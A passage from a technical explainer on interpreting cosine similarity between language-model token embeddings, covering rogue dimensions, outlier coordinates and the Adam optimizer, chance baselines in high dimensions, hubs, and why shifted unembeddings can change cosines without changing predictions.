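If w starts with 10, all three vectors have the same first coordinate, which raises every cosine but doesn't change their order. u and w are still the most similar pair, and u and v are still the least similar. If w starts with −10, the nearest neighbour of u becomes v, even though u and v are exact opposites in every other coordinate.

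A large constant coordinate is a special case of the shared mean vector, and centering sets it to zero. It can't change the order of the cosines if all vectors are equally long, and otherwise it usually changes the order little. Centering doesn't remove a coordinate with a large variance. Such a coordinate can also be present without raising the average cosine. If half the tokens have 10 there and half have −10, the positive and negative terms cancel over random pairs.

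To put numbers on this, scale every vector to length 1 and let m_k and σ_k be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate k over all tokens. For two tokens drawn at random, the term from coordinate k has

average m_k² and variance σ_k⁴ + 2 m_k² σ_k²

The variance is zero if the coordinate is constant, and it grows very quickly with σ_k. Suppose a matrix has 768 uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero, and one has ten times the standard deviation of the others. That coordinate accounts for about 12% of the squared length of a typical vector but 93% of the variance in cosines between random pairs. If it had only three times the standard deviation of the others, it would account for about 10% of that variance.

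### Rogue dimensions in four older models

The standard measurements come from Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), whose paper *All Bark and No Bite* introduced the term "rogue dimensions". They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a 2019 model that learns to predict a text's tokens in random order), each with 768 coordinates and 12 layers. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model, drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens, and averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine over these pairs at every layer. Then they removed the coordinates with the highest averages and correlated the new cosines with the original ones. The square of this correlation, r², is the share of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

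The table shows the embedding layer (layer 0) and one late layer of each model.

| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Top coordinate's share of it | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.484 | 5.4% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT | 0 | 0.066 | 15.9% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
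| RoBERTa | 0 | 0.143 | 72.6% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet | 0 | 0.037 | 30.0% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |

In the late layers, cosine similarity depends almost entirely on a few coordinates. In XLNet's last layer, the most extreme coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate is removed, the r² between the original and new cosine similarities is 0.028.

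In the embedding layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, by contrast, the cosines hardly change when the top coordinate is removed. That coordinate accounts for 30% of XLNet's average cosine, but the average is so small that this adds only about 0.01 to a typical cosine. Rogue dimensions are therefore mostly a problem when comparing hidden states, and warnings based on late layers don't apply to the rows of an embedding matrix.

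RoBERTa is the exception, though its rogue dimension may not come from the token embeddings. Timkey and van Schijndel used models from the Hugging Face Transformers library, where RoBERTa's standard layer-0 output is the LayerNorm of the summed token and position embeddings. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020), Luo, Kulmizev and Mao found outliers in one of RoBERTa's position embeddings, and similar patterns in the learned gains and biases of its LayerNorms. The lengths in the previous section also predict an average cosine of only 0.03 for RoBERTa-base's token embeddings, compared with 0.143 in this table. Some of that gap must come from the sampling, since common tokens appear in many more pairs when tokens are drawn from running text.

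The ranking orders coordinates by their average term, so it would miss a coordinate with a mean of zero and a huge variance. Timkey and van Schijndel partly address this with a second analysis, in which they removed the coordinates with the highest variance and compared Euclidean distances. For the embedding layers of GPT-2 and BERT, r² was again at least 0.996. Their published Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures in all 13 layers, which looks like a copying error, so the second analysis adds no evidence for those two models.

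They also tested whether the model depends on the coordinates that dominate cosine. In each of the last four layers, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates hardly changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller. They add that removing a dominant coordinate often changes the predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but not in proportion to its effect on cosine.

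Large coordinates can strongly affect a model's accuracy. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) disabled two of BERT's 768 coordinates in every layer by zeroing 48 LayerNorm parameters. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing two random coordinates had no effect. So a coordinate's size alone is not a reason to discard it as noise.

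### Does standardization help?

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. All coordinates then have the same variance, so none can dominate the cosine just because its values are larger. They tested it on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences and measured the rank correlation between cosines and ratings.

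Standardization improved agreement with the human ratings in all layers except the early ones of BERT. Centering alone helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates kept their very high variance. Replacing coordinate values by their ranks also helped everywhere, though often less than standardization did. The last layers still contained much information about word meaning that the uncorrected cosine did not reflect, because a few coordinates dominated it.

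The case for standardizing token embeddings is weaker, since a few large coordinates dominate their cosine similarities less. Standardizing can also do harm by enlarging coordinates in which tokens barely differ. GPT-2's embedding matrix has a group of coordinates with large means and small variances, and the model represents position mostly in these coordinates. Standardization makes the small differences between tokens there count as much as differences in other coordinates.

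### Why single coordinates become large

In theory, no coordinate of the residual stream should be special, because one can rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour (see the first section). *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to compress models. Its Hadamard matrices spread each coordinate's value over all the others, which removes the outliers from the activations without changing the output.

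In the four-coordinate example, one such rotation, a Hadamard rotation, turns u into (5.5, 2.5, 5.5, 6.5) and v into (4.5, 7.5, 4.5, 3.5). Their cosine is still 0.83, but the four terms are now 0.23, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.21. Removing any one coordinate leaves a cosine between 0.79 and 0.98. The large component that both vectors share is as long as before, but it no longer lies along an axis. A rogue dimension therefore occurs when a large component happens to lie along a coordinate axis, and an explanation has to account for both its size and its alignment.

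Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the second question in a 200-million-parameter model. Typical layers had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They mainly measured kurtosis, which is 3 for values that follow a bell curve and higher when some are extreme. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model but almost exactly 3 after the same vectors were randomly rotated.

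Elhage and colleagues tested whether LayerNorm causes the outliers, because its gains act on single coordinates. The outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that has one gain for all coordinates. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was about 3. This is good evidence that transformers don't need special coordinates and that rounding errors don't cause them. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimizer, Adam.

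Adam depends on the choice of axes because it scales each parameter's update separately. If the first gradient for two parameters is (3, 1), plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 1), while Adam divides each entry by its own size and takes a step proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, compute Adam's step there and rotate back, the step is proportional to (1, 0). Gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes.

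Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent it stayed near 0, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept an Adam-like optimizer but had it compute its gradient averages in rotated axes, which also practically eliminated the outliers. These experiments are strong evidence that Adam causes outliers to line up with coordinates, though Caples and Neuhaus say they don't know the exact mechanism.

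Researchers agree less about why the values are so large. *S2D* (2026) regards extreme magnitudes mainly as an artifact of the optimizer. Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) that models use them to control normalization. RMSNorm divides all coordinates by the same number, and a large coordinate increases that number. In the example, the 10 in u shrinks the other normalized coordinates from (0.67, −1.33, 1.33) to (0.19, −0.38, 0.38). The gain can then remove the large coordinate itself. In one of Qiu et al.'s models, the gain for the outlier coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1.

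Their experiments suggest that the outliers serve a function. Capping activations at 1,000 slightly worsened the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model, and capping them at 100 made training diverge. When they gave the model a separate gate for rescaling, the outliers shrank and the loss improved a little. The two views are compatible, since a model may benefit from a large component while Adam causes that component to lie along an axis. This alignment would also be useful, because a gain can suppress a single coordinate but not a direction that spans several.

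If the next layer applies such a gain, the raw cosine can completely misrepresent how similar the layer's inputs are. For example, normalizing u and v with a gain of 0.004 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others changes their cosine from 0.83 to almost exactly −1.

### Outliers and token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the outlier coordinates in a token's hidden states correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data. To test whether frequency is a cause, they trained three smaller BERT models. In the training text for one of them, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. Removing the outlier that this model relied on most lowered its MNLI accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%, compared with 79.6% to 66.9% for the model trained on ordinary sentences. The altered text also made the model worse overall,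 and they acknowledge that this may explain part of the smaller drop.

More recent evidence connects outliers to the unembeddings. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its activation was among the largest 1% for at least half of 50,000 text fragments. By this definition, each model had 4 to 38 outliers out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

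In five of the models, these coordinates push predictions towards common tokens by a nearly constant amount. Setting all 36 outliers of Pythia-12B to zero lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only the outliers left, it predicted " the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments. BERT, by contrast, predicts more common tokens once its outliers are removed. The exceptions among the eight models include OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the only two tied models in the sample. Their outliers contribute almost nothing to the logits of the tokens they favour. Tying may therefore prevent this use of outliers, but two models are too few to tell.

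Macocco and colleagues report that unembedding values in the outlier coordinates tend to correlate with token frequency, positively or negatively, much more strongly than values in other coordinates. Comparing unembeddings in the outlier coordinates therefore partly compares token frequencies. But a strong correlation doesn't require large values. If the hidden state has a value of 50 in some coordinate, an unembedding value of 0.1 adds 5 to the logit. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to the logits of the favoured tokens as the other 5,084 coordinates together. If the unembedding values there are of ordinary size, those 36 coordinates make up only 0.7% of an unembedding's squared length, so cosine gives them very little weight despite their large effect on the output.

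Coordinate 138 of GPT-2's token embeddings also tracks frequency, with higher values for common tokens. Its mean is far from zero, its variance is unusually high, and many of the model's later LayerNorms amplify it. Even so, no single coordinate has much influence on cosines in GPT-2's embedding layer, as the r² of 0.999 shows.

Frequency also affects newer embedding matrices, although these results are not about single coordinates. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* found a correlation of about −0.5 between a token's log-frequency and how much its embedding varied between training checkpoints. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that frequency affects the embeddings' geometry throughout training, but can't fully separate this effect from those of other word properties.

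Qiu and colleagues found fixed coordinates with persistently large values in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. Their figures are averages over the hidden states of all layers, so they don't show whether these models' embedding matrices have rogue dimensions, which anyone with the weights can check.

### A check for any embedding matrix

The check needs only the matrix and takes a few lines of code.

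1. Divide every token vector by its length. Compute the mean m_k and the standard deviation σ_k of each coordinate over the vocabulary.
2. Compute m_k² for each coordinate and divide by the sum over all coordinates. This is the coordinate's share of the average cosine. If the sum itself is close to zero, a large share is harmless.
3. Do the same with σ_k⁴ + 2 m_k² σ_k². This shows which coordinates change the cosines of individual pairs. In a matrix with 768 equally important coordinates, each would have a share of 0.13%.
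4. Remove the top one, three and five coordinates from the list in step 3, and compute the cosines of 100,000 random pairs before and after. Square the correlation between the two sets of cosines to get r².
5. For a few hundred tokens, compare the ten nearest neighbours before and after the removal.

The last step is necessary because r² describes typical pairs, and nearest neighbours are by definition unusual. RoBERTa's r² of 0.81 means that the part of the cosine that the remaining coordinates can't explain has a standard deviation 44% as large as that of the cosine itself, which is easily enough to reorder a list of close neighbours.

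Repeating the check after rotating the vectors from step 1 onto their principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which they are uncorrelated, is also useful. The rotation leaves every cosine unchanged but reveals any dominant direction that combines several of the original coordinates. On these axes, the values from step 3 add up exactly to the variance of the cosine between two randomly drawn tokens. If one direction dominates after the rotation but no coordinate did before it, standardizing the original coordinates will not reliably remove that dominance.

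## How high must a cosine be to differ from chance?

Even in a matrix with no shared mean vector and no oversized coordinates, unrelated tokens rarely have a cosine of exactly 0, because unrelated directions still overlap slightly by chance. The size of this overlap depends on the number of dimensions, and the largest overlap also depends on how many pairs one compares.

### Two random directions

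Take two vectors of length 1 that point in independent random directions in d dimensions. Rotating the axes until the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0) leaves the cosine unchanged, and the cosine is then just the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine of a random pair therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

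1/√d

which is 0.036 at d = 768 (GPT-2 Small) and 0.016 at d = 4,096 (Llama 3.1 8B). Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the whole distribution. The density at a cosine of ρ is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((d−3)/2), and the corresponding angles follow a bell curve closely from about five dimensions upwards. In 768 dimensions, 95% of random pairs form an angle between about 86 and 94 degrees.

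Suppose someone chooses two tokens to compare before computing their cosine, and it is 0.1 at d = 768. This is 2.8 standard deviations above zero. By the exact tail formula in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), about one random pair in 360 has a cosine that high. At d = 4,096, the same cosine is 6.4 standard deviations above zero, and fewer than one random pair in ten billion would reach it.

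### Searching for the best match

Most people pick one token and search the whole vocabulary for its nearest neighbours, which means comparing it with 50,000 others and keeping the highest cosines. If one random pair in 360 exceeds 0.1, about 140 of 50,000 random vectors will exceed it too. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore no evidence for a neighbour found this way, although it is good evidence for a pair chosen in advance.

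A short calculation shows roughly how high the best match gets. The chance that a random cosine exceeds t is at most exp(−dt²/2). With V vectors to choose from, the expected number above t is at most V · exp(−dt²/2), and this falls to 1 at

t = √(2 ln V / d)

For V = 50,000 and d = 768, that gives 0.17. The best match typically reaches only about 0.15, because the exponential overstates the tail. Keeping the risk of a chance match below 1% requires a threshold of about 0.18.

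Searching the entire matrix for its most similar pair means comparing 1.25 billion cosines. A limit theorem by Cai and colleagues predicts a cosine of about 0.22 for the closest pair among 50,000 random vectors. Guha simulated sets of random vectors and fitted a formula to the lowest maximum cosine in 1,000 trials. Extrapolated to 50,000 vectors, his formula gives 0.21.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to random vectors with the dimensions and vocabulary sizes of four models.

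| Model size | Dimensions | Vocabulary | 1% of pairs exceed | Best match to one token | Closest pair overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 262,144 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7,168 | 129,280 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The size of the vocabulary matters much less than the number of dimensions, because V enters only through its logarithm.

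If one draws a random vector in the embedding space of GPT-2 Large and lists the ten tokens with the highest cosines, the tokens usually seem unrelated. But perhaps one list in five has an apparent theme, such as verbs in the third person singular. Anyone who interprets a direction inside a model by its closest tokens should therefore expect some meaningless directions to produce coherent lists.

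Two tokens on such a list needn't resemble each other, either. " female" and " alt" were both among the closest tokens to one random vector, but their cosine with each other was 0.06. In 1,280 dimensions, the closest tokens to a random vector have a cosine of roughly 0.1 with it, so their shared similarity to that vector adds only about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to their cosine with each other.

### When the variance is uneven

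All of this assumes that the vectors are spread evenly over the available directions. In real matrices, they vary more along some directions than others. Let λ_k be the variance of the centered embeddings along the k-th principal axis. The dot product of two random tokens then has a variance of Σλ_k², while a typical squared length is Σλ_k. The variance of the cosine is therefore approximately Σλ_k² / (Σλ_k)², and its inverse is the effective dimension:

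d_eff = (Σ_k λ_k)² / Σ_k λ_k²

If all λ_k are equal, d_eff is d. If only 100 of 768 directions have any variance and they share it equally, d_eff is 100, so the standard deviation of random cosines rises from 0.036 to 0.1, and the best chance match among 50,000 vectors rises from 0.15 to about 0.40. A single high-variance coordinate can raise the standard deviation by a similar amount. In the previous section's example, one of 768 coordinates has ten times the standard deviation of the others, and d_eff is only about 70.

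*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) reports that the cosines measured between whitened embeddings followed a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/d, as predicted. For embeddings that are centered but not whitened, the paper predicts a larger variance and suggests using the inverse of that variance to measure effective dimensionality.

We can roughly estimate this for a few current models. Guha published the average cosine plus two standard deviations, and *Kronecker Embeddings* gives the average for some of the same models. Half the difference is the standard deviation. The last two columns compare the best chance match in an evenly spread matrix with the best match under a bell curve with the model's own average and standard deviation.

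| Model | Dimensions | Standard deviation | Effective dimension | Best match, even spread | Best match, actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.076 | 170 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.071 | 200 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.090 | 120 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5,120 | 0.026 | 1,400 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7,168 | 0.025 | 1,700 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

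These are estimates from rounded averages, and the DeepSeek row combines two versions of the model. The cosines are also uncentered, so part of their spread comes from tokens containing different amounts of the mean vector. Real relationships between tokens also widen the spread, which makes the values in the last column somewhat too high. Unusually heavy tails would make them too low. Still, a cosine of 0.3 between neighbours in Llama 3.2 1B is unremarkable given the spread of cosines in that matrix, even though it would be far above chance under the 1/√d rule.

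### A baseline from the matrix itself

Measuring the chance level is safer than deriving it from the embedding dimension d. For a pair chosen in advance, one can compute the cosines of 100,000 random pairs from the same matrix and see what share of them is higher than the chosen pair's cosine.

Some tokens have high cosines with everything, so a search needs a baseline for each token. A neighbour's score is its cosine minus the mean of the token's cosines with the entire vocabulary, divided by their standard deviation. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025) proves that these cosines approach a normal distribution in high dimensions if the coordinates are independent and identically distributed. Under a normal distribution, the highest of 50,000 chance scores is about 4.2, and the highest of 128,000 is about 4.4. A score of 4 is therefore unremarkable, but chance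 is very unlikely to produce a score of 10.

Token embeddings don't fully satisfy the independence assumption, so shuffling is a better test when the result is close. This means rotating the matrix onto its principal axes, then shuffling each column separately, so that each fake token combines coordinates from different real tokens. The fake matrix keeps the mean, variance and extreme values along every axis, but loses any relationship between particular tokens. If a real token's best match is higher than 99% of the best matches in the fake matrix, chance is a poor explanation for it.

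Shuffling also destroys the resemblance between rare tokens, so the cosine between two of them can exceed this baseline even if their meanings are unrelated. One should draw the comparison pairs from tokens of similar frequency to rule this out.

### A cut-off at two standard deviations

Guha's threshold, which he calls a heuristic, is far too low for finding related tokens, though it has the advantage of using the matrix's own distribution.

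If cosines follow a bell curve, 2.3% of pairs are above the cut-off by chance. That is about 1,100 neighbours for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, and about 2,900 in Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256. If a Llama 3 token had 100 truly related tokens and all of them were above the cut-off, they would make up only about 3% of the tokens there. Guha's threshold for Llama 3 8B is 0.059, which is lower than the cosine of 0.07 that the closest of 128,000 evenly spread random vectors would have.

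The cut-off also causes a problem in his argument about capacity. For Llama 2 7B, the cut-off is 0.0645. His formula for random vectors allows only 277 directions whose cosines all stay within it, but the model has 32,000 tokens, so Guha concludes that training packs directions far more efficiently than chance. However, the formula limits the largest cosine in a set, whereas a few percent of the model's pairs, or around ten million, exceed the cut-off by construction. A fair comparison uses the same statistic for random vectors, which is 2/√4096 = 0.031 however many vectors there are. By this measure, Llama 2's embeddings are less orthogonal than random ones.

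Guha describes a right tail that extends further than the left in the models whose cosines cluster around zero. Chance alone would make the tails of an evenly spread matrix symmetrical, so the surplus on the right roughly indicates how many pairs have something in common. If 1,300 tokens lie more than two standard deviations above the average and 1,100 lie more than two below it, perhaps 200 of the 1,300 have high cosines for some reason other than chance, though the count doesn't show which ones.

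### What the highest cosines contain

Guha finds mostly variants of the same word in the far right tail, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, and these tokens are typically at the centre of a cluster of such variants. Related words with different spellings, such as "cat" and "dog", have lower cosines. He suggests that these words share a direction such as "animal" rather than pointing directly towards each other, though he says that this is speculative.

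He also repeats a classic test from older word vectors, computing king − man + woman and looking for "queen". After he excluded tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women", both "queen" and "girl" were among the 40 closest, but "queen" was not first. This is weaker evidence for relational structure than it seems, because the query still contains the full vectors for "king" and "woman", and "queen" and "girl" might be close to those anyway.

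*Kronecker Embeddings* measured the preference for spelling in six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The test used 20 English words from four groups, such as "run", "runs", "running", "runner" and "ran". It centered the input embeddings and retrieved each word's five nearest neighbours. A neighbour counted as a typographic variant if it differed from the word only in case, spaces or surrounding punctuation.

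Averaged over all models and groups, 46% of the neighbours were typographic variants. In a random matrix of the same size, almost none were. Two of the groups gave distorted results, partly because some of their words consist of several tokens that share a piece. In the other two groups, 68% of the neighbours were variants. In DeepSeek V3, all five neighbours of "run" were "run" with a different case, space or punctuation mark, so the list did not include "running", "runner" or "ran".

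A list of five is very short for this purpose, because a large vocabulary can easily contain five ways of writing a common word, and these fill the list before any relative appears. A separate test in the same paper covered the ten nearest neighbours in a small GPT-2-style model trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Only 10% were typographic variants, and 28% belonged to a hand-made list of the word's relatives. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since this model was much smaller and the probe words were different, but they suggest that one should merge typographic variants before judging what else a neighbourhood contains.

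These variants are truly related, and their cosines are far above chance. But "run" and "Run" are the same word, so a high cosine between them is poor evidence that the matrix also places words by meaning.

### Do other models have the same cosines?

Accidental overlaps should differ between two models that started from different random weights, so any agreement between their cosines has to come from something they both learned. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested this within three model families (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2). Models in the same family share a tokenizer but differ in size.

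One study took the same 20,000 tokens from every model, computed all pairwise cosines, and correlated them between models. With 200 million pairs, chance would produce a correlation extremely close to zero. Most pairs of models in the same family had a high correlation, even though their embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

Part of the correlation may come from the mean vector and its link to token frequency rather than from meaning, because Lee and colleagues don't describe centering the vectors first.

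Their second test is less open to this objection. They approximated each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. Shifting all embeddings by the same vector doesn't change these weights. Two random lists of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would share 0.002 tokens on average, so the weights can agree only if a token has largely the same neighbours in both models. They agreed closely for most tokens. Some tokens had a similarity of 0, and Lee and colleagues suspect these are under-trained tokens whose vectors are still random.

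The two tests disagree. In the larger Llama 3 models, which are untied, the correlation between all pairwise cosines was high for the unembeddings but low for the input embeddings. It was also low for Gemma 2. Yet the local weights showed the same broad agreement for Llama 3's input embeddings and for Gemma 2. Most cosines in an untied input matrix are probably close to zero and differ by chance, while the few highest ones are reproducible. If so, the top of a neighbour list is trustworthy even in a matrix where the difference between 0.01 and 0.03 means nothing.

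Models in the same family probably also share much of their training data, and spelling variants alone could produce a good deal of this local agreement. The result shows that the neighbours did not arise by chance, but they may not be semantically related.

### Tokens that are close to everything

Lee and colleagues also list neighbours from GPT-2 Medium, and some odd fragments appear repeatedly. "theless" is a reasonable neighbour of "But", but it is also listed for "conspiring" and "oit". "mathemat" is listed for "acial", "ussed" and "oit". Tokens like these may be hubs, which are vectors that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others.

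If every token has a list of its ten nearest neighbours, the average token appears on ten lists, but a hub appears on hundreds or thousands. The usual explanation is that distances between random points become almost equal in high dimensions, so a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others. For cosine, closeness to the average direction matters instead. A token's average cosine with the vocabulary equals the dot product of its normalized vector with the mean of all the normalized vectors. A token that points more towards that mean therefore has a higher average cosine and tends to appear on more lists.

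*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) looked for hubs in five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It defined a hub as a token that appeared on at least 100 lists of ten neighbours. The next table shows its results for comparisons between unembeddings. The distances are between vectors of length 1, so they rank neighbours in the same order as cosine does.

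| Model | Number of hubs | Lists with the biggest hub |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 153 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 213 | 480 |
| Mistral-7B | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama-3-8B | 157 | 9,633 |
| OPT-6.7B | 131 | 17,868 |

In OPT, one token is among the ten nearest neighbours of about a third of the vocabulary. The biggest hubs in OPT include the padding token and an unused placeholder called "madeupword0000". In Llama and Mistral, the biggest hubs are mostly fragments of code punctuation with line breaks, and in Pythia they include "neighb" and "disappe". None of these can be meaningfully similar to thousands of other tokens, so Nielsen and colleagues call them nuisance hubs. The researchers expect similar hubs among input embeddings but did not test for them.

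Hubs are harmless when a model compares a final hidden state with the unembeddings to predict the next token. The tokens that most often rank among the ten most probable include "the", "and" and the comma, which is expected because these tokens are common. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Comparing hidden states with each other again produced nuisance hubs, often among texts with unrelated meanings.

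High dimensionality can't be the whole cause of the hubs in the table, because random directions are spread evenly around the origin and none is expected to be closer to the rest than any other. Measured in the same way as in the table, Pythia's unembeddings had no hubs after 512, 4,000 or 16,000 training steps, 8 after 64,000, and 213 at the end of training. Something in training must therefore produce the hubs. Under-trained tokens are an obvious candidate, since training pushes their unembeddings in a common direction, but Nielsen and colleagues leave the cause open.

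One can check whether a surprising neighbour is a hub by counting how many other tokens have it among their ten nearest. A token such as "cat" may well appear on a dozen of these lists because the vocabulary contains a dozen related tokens. If the neighbour appears on several hundred lists, its high cosine reflects that token's closeness to tokens in general more than a specific relation between the pair.

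## Does a high cosine show that the model treats two tokens alike?

The cosine between two tokens can be a poor guide to how the model treats them, even when it is far above chance and isn't caused by hubs or oversized coordinates. On the output side, a model treats two tokens alike if it gives them similar probabilities in the same contexts. But many different sets of unembeddings produce the same probabilities, and the cosine between the same two tokens can vary from set to set.

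Two models are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every input, even if their parameters differ. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a quantity that differs between equivalent models is a property of the parameterization, not the model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, apply the same principle to measures that compare whole networks.

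### Shifting all the unembeddings

A high cosine between two tokens' unembeddings does not show that the model treats them alike. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, proves that for any softmax model and any two tokens, one can build an equivalent model in which the cosine between their unembeddings is 1 or −1. Nielsen had published the core of the argument in March 2026, in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*.

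The proof uses the shift from the first section. Adding the same vector c to every unembedding does not change the softmax output, so we can choose c freely. Let a and b be the unembeddings of the two tokens, and assume a ≠ b.

- With c = −(a + b)/2, they become (a − b)/2 and −(a − b)/2. These are exact opposites, so the cosine is −1.
- With c = a − 2b, they become 2(a − b) and a − b. These point the same way, so the cosine is 1.

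In Nielsen's example, a = (1, 0.5) and b = (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8.

| Vector added to every unembedding | a becomes | b becomes | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |
| (0, −1.5) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 |

If the final hidden state is h = (2, 1), the first token's logit is 0.5 higher than the second's in every row, so the first token is 1.65 times as probable as the second.

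Adding a vector c to every embedding has the same effect as moving the origin to −c. The cosine between two embeddings a and b depends on the angle between the lines from the origin to a and to b. This angle is small when the origin is far away and 180 degrees when the origin is at the midpoint between a and b. Every angle in between occurs for some origin, so the choice of c can give the cosine any value from −1 to 1.

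The shift doesn't have to be extreme. If two vectors have GPT-2's average length of 4 and its average cosine of 0.27, their midpoint is 3.2 from the origin. Training already gave GPT-2's embeddings a mean vector of length 2.05.

A shift can't set every cosine to an arbitrary value, though, because every token gets the same c. Placing the origin at the midpoint of one pair gives that pair a cosine of −1, and the tokens' positions relative to that origin determine the other cosines.

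Nielsen concludes that the cosine "does not give any information on the probabilities assigned by the model". This is correct as a statement about all possible models but too strong for trained ones. Training doesn't pick at random among equivalent models, and Press and Wolf found that cosines between output embeddings correlate with human ratings. The theorem shows only that a high cosine does not guarantee that the model treats two tokens alike. The experiments with Coupled Adam showed that the choice of c also depends on details that have little to do with language, such as the optimizer.

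### After centering

Centering removes this freedom, because adding c to every unembedding also adds c to the mean, and subtracting the mean cancels it. Nielsen points out that two tokens with a low cosine can still be probable in the same contexts after centering, even if all vectors have the same length. Four vectors of length 1 with a mean of zero are enough to show this.

| Token | Unembedding | Logit for h = (0, 50) | Probability |
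|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.995, 0.1) | 5 | 50% |
| B | (0.995, −0.1) | −5 | 0.002% |
| C | (−0.995, 0.1) | 5 | 50% |
| D | (−0.995, −0.1) | −5 | 0.002% |

A and B have a cosine of 0.98, but A is about 22,000 times as probable as B. A and C have a cosine of −0.98 and exactly the same probability. If the hidden state h is (0, −50) in another context, B and D become the more probable tokens. If the hidden states vary only along the second axis, the model always gives A and C the same probability.

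The example works because the hidden states vary only in the direction in which the unembeddings differ least. If we multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every hidden state by 10, the logits stay the same, but the four unembeddings now form almost a square, and the cosines between A and B and between A and C are both about 0. So the extreme cosines came from the scale of one coordinate. Steck and colleagues found the same rescaling problem in recommender systems.

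### Which rankings are possible

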